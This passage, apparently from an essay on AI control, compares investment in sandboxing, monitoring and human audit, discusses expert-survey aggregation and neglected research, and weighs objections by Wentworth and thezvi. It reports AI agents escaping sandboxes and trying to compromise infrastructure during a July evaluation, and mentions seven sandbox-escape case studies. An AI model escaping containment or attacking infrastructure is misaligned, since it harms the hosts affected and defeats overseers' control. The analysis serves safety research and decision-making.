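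Containment also has weaknesses. The SC Media author's team presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes from popular coding tools, in which the boundary failed because trusted software outside the sandbox acted on what the agent produced. Extending the boundary to cover all of that software is much more work than closing a network connection. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer cited by InfoCom said that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments.

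Much of the disagreement depends on quantities that a company can measure. In the earlier invented example, a one-point improvement in monitoring was worth more than a one-point improvement in containment only if auditors and responders stopped at least 77% of flagged attempts. The case for detection depends partly on how often a flag leads to a stop, and the case for containment partly on how much work the agent loses, but neither figure appears in the public arguments. The SC Media column concedes that nobody knows what preventing the July incident would have cost.

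### Expert ratings and neglected research

Experts can estimate how much progress a given amount of research would make, which control evaluations can't do. But if experts in a survey rate each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, multiplying the average scores can produce a ranking that none of them believes.

The survey should multiply each expert's importance and tractability ratings before averaging across experts, because averaging first can reverse a ranking that all the experts share. Suppose one expert gives monitoring 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, another gives it 1 and 5, and both give sandboxing 4 and 2. Each expert's ratings put sandboxing ahead by 8 to 5. But averaging first gives monitoring 3 for both importance and tractability, so it scores 9 and beats sandboxing's 8.

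Broad categories also make expert ratings hard to interpret. An expert who rates "monitoring" highly could mean more accurate monitors, cheaper monitors or wider use of existing ones, and only the first two clearly require research. Experts who have all read about the same incident may also make the same mistake, so agreement among 50 of them could be much weaker evidence than 50 independent opinions.

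Another approach is to look for neglected areas, where easy gains may remain. The July 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* sorts 39 papers into 17 categories. Access control and tests of escape have six papers each and isolation has five, but no category covers human oversight. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the survey's scope was the technical boundary between an agent and the computer it runs on. It is consistent, though, with the lack of published tests of human reviewers at AI companies, such as planted-flaw tests. Even a neglected area may be a poor investment, since researchers may have avoided it because companies won't share the data.

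### Harm without deliberate subversion

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that deliberate subversion isn't the most likely route to disaster. If he is right, a developer could use a control evaluation to rank the three layers perfectly and still spend money on the wrong problem. For example, an AI system might produce safety research that looks sound but is wrong, and people might rely on it when they build something more powerful. Because the system wouldn't have attempted any harm, a red team would have no attack to imitate.

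Defenders of control research can reply that the most likely disaster isn't necessarily the one that research can do most to prevent. They can also point out that the same protections work against agents with other goals. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, but a stricter sandbox or an earlier stop would still have protected Hugging Face.

Wentworth's objection can affect how money is divided between the layers, as well as how much control research gets, because some layers help more than others with other kinds of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of work on sandboxes prevents 3 units of harm from deliberate subversion and none from honest mistakes, while a year of work on human audit prevents 2 units from subversion and 4 from mistakes. A control evaluation would rank the sandbox work higher, by 3 units to 2, because it counts only subversion, but audit prevents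 more harm in total, by 6 units to 3.

A related objection is that monitoring, sandboxing and escalation don't change what the agent is inclined to do. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi calls AI control a fine additional defence, but doesn't accept catching a misaligned model's constant escape attempts as a medium- or long-term solution. He thinks developers who patch one symptom after another are "sitting on a time bomb", but those who use each failure to find the underlying problem can succeed.

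OpenAI's own measurements suggest that a ranking of layers can leave out a large reduction in harmful attempts. After the incident, the company tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it had been. These experiments were preliminary, and a model that hides its intentions might respond differently. A control evaluation would not measure this reduction, because it takes the harmful attempts as given.
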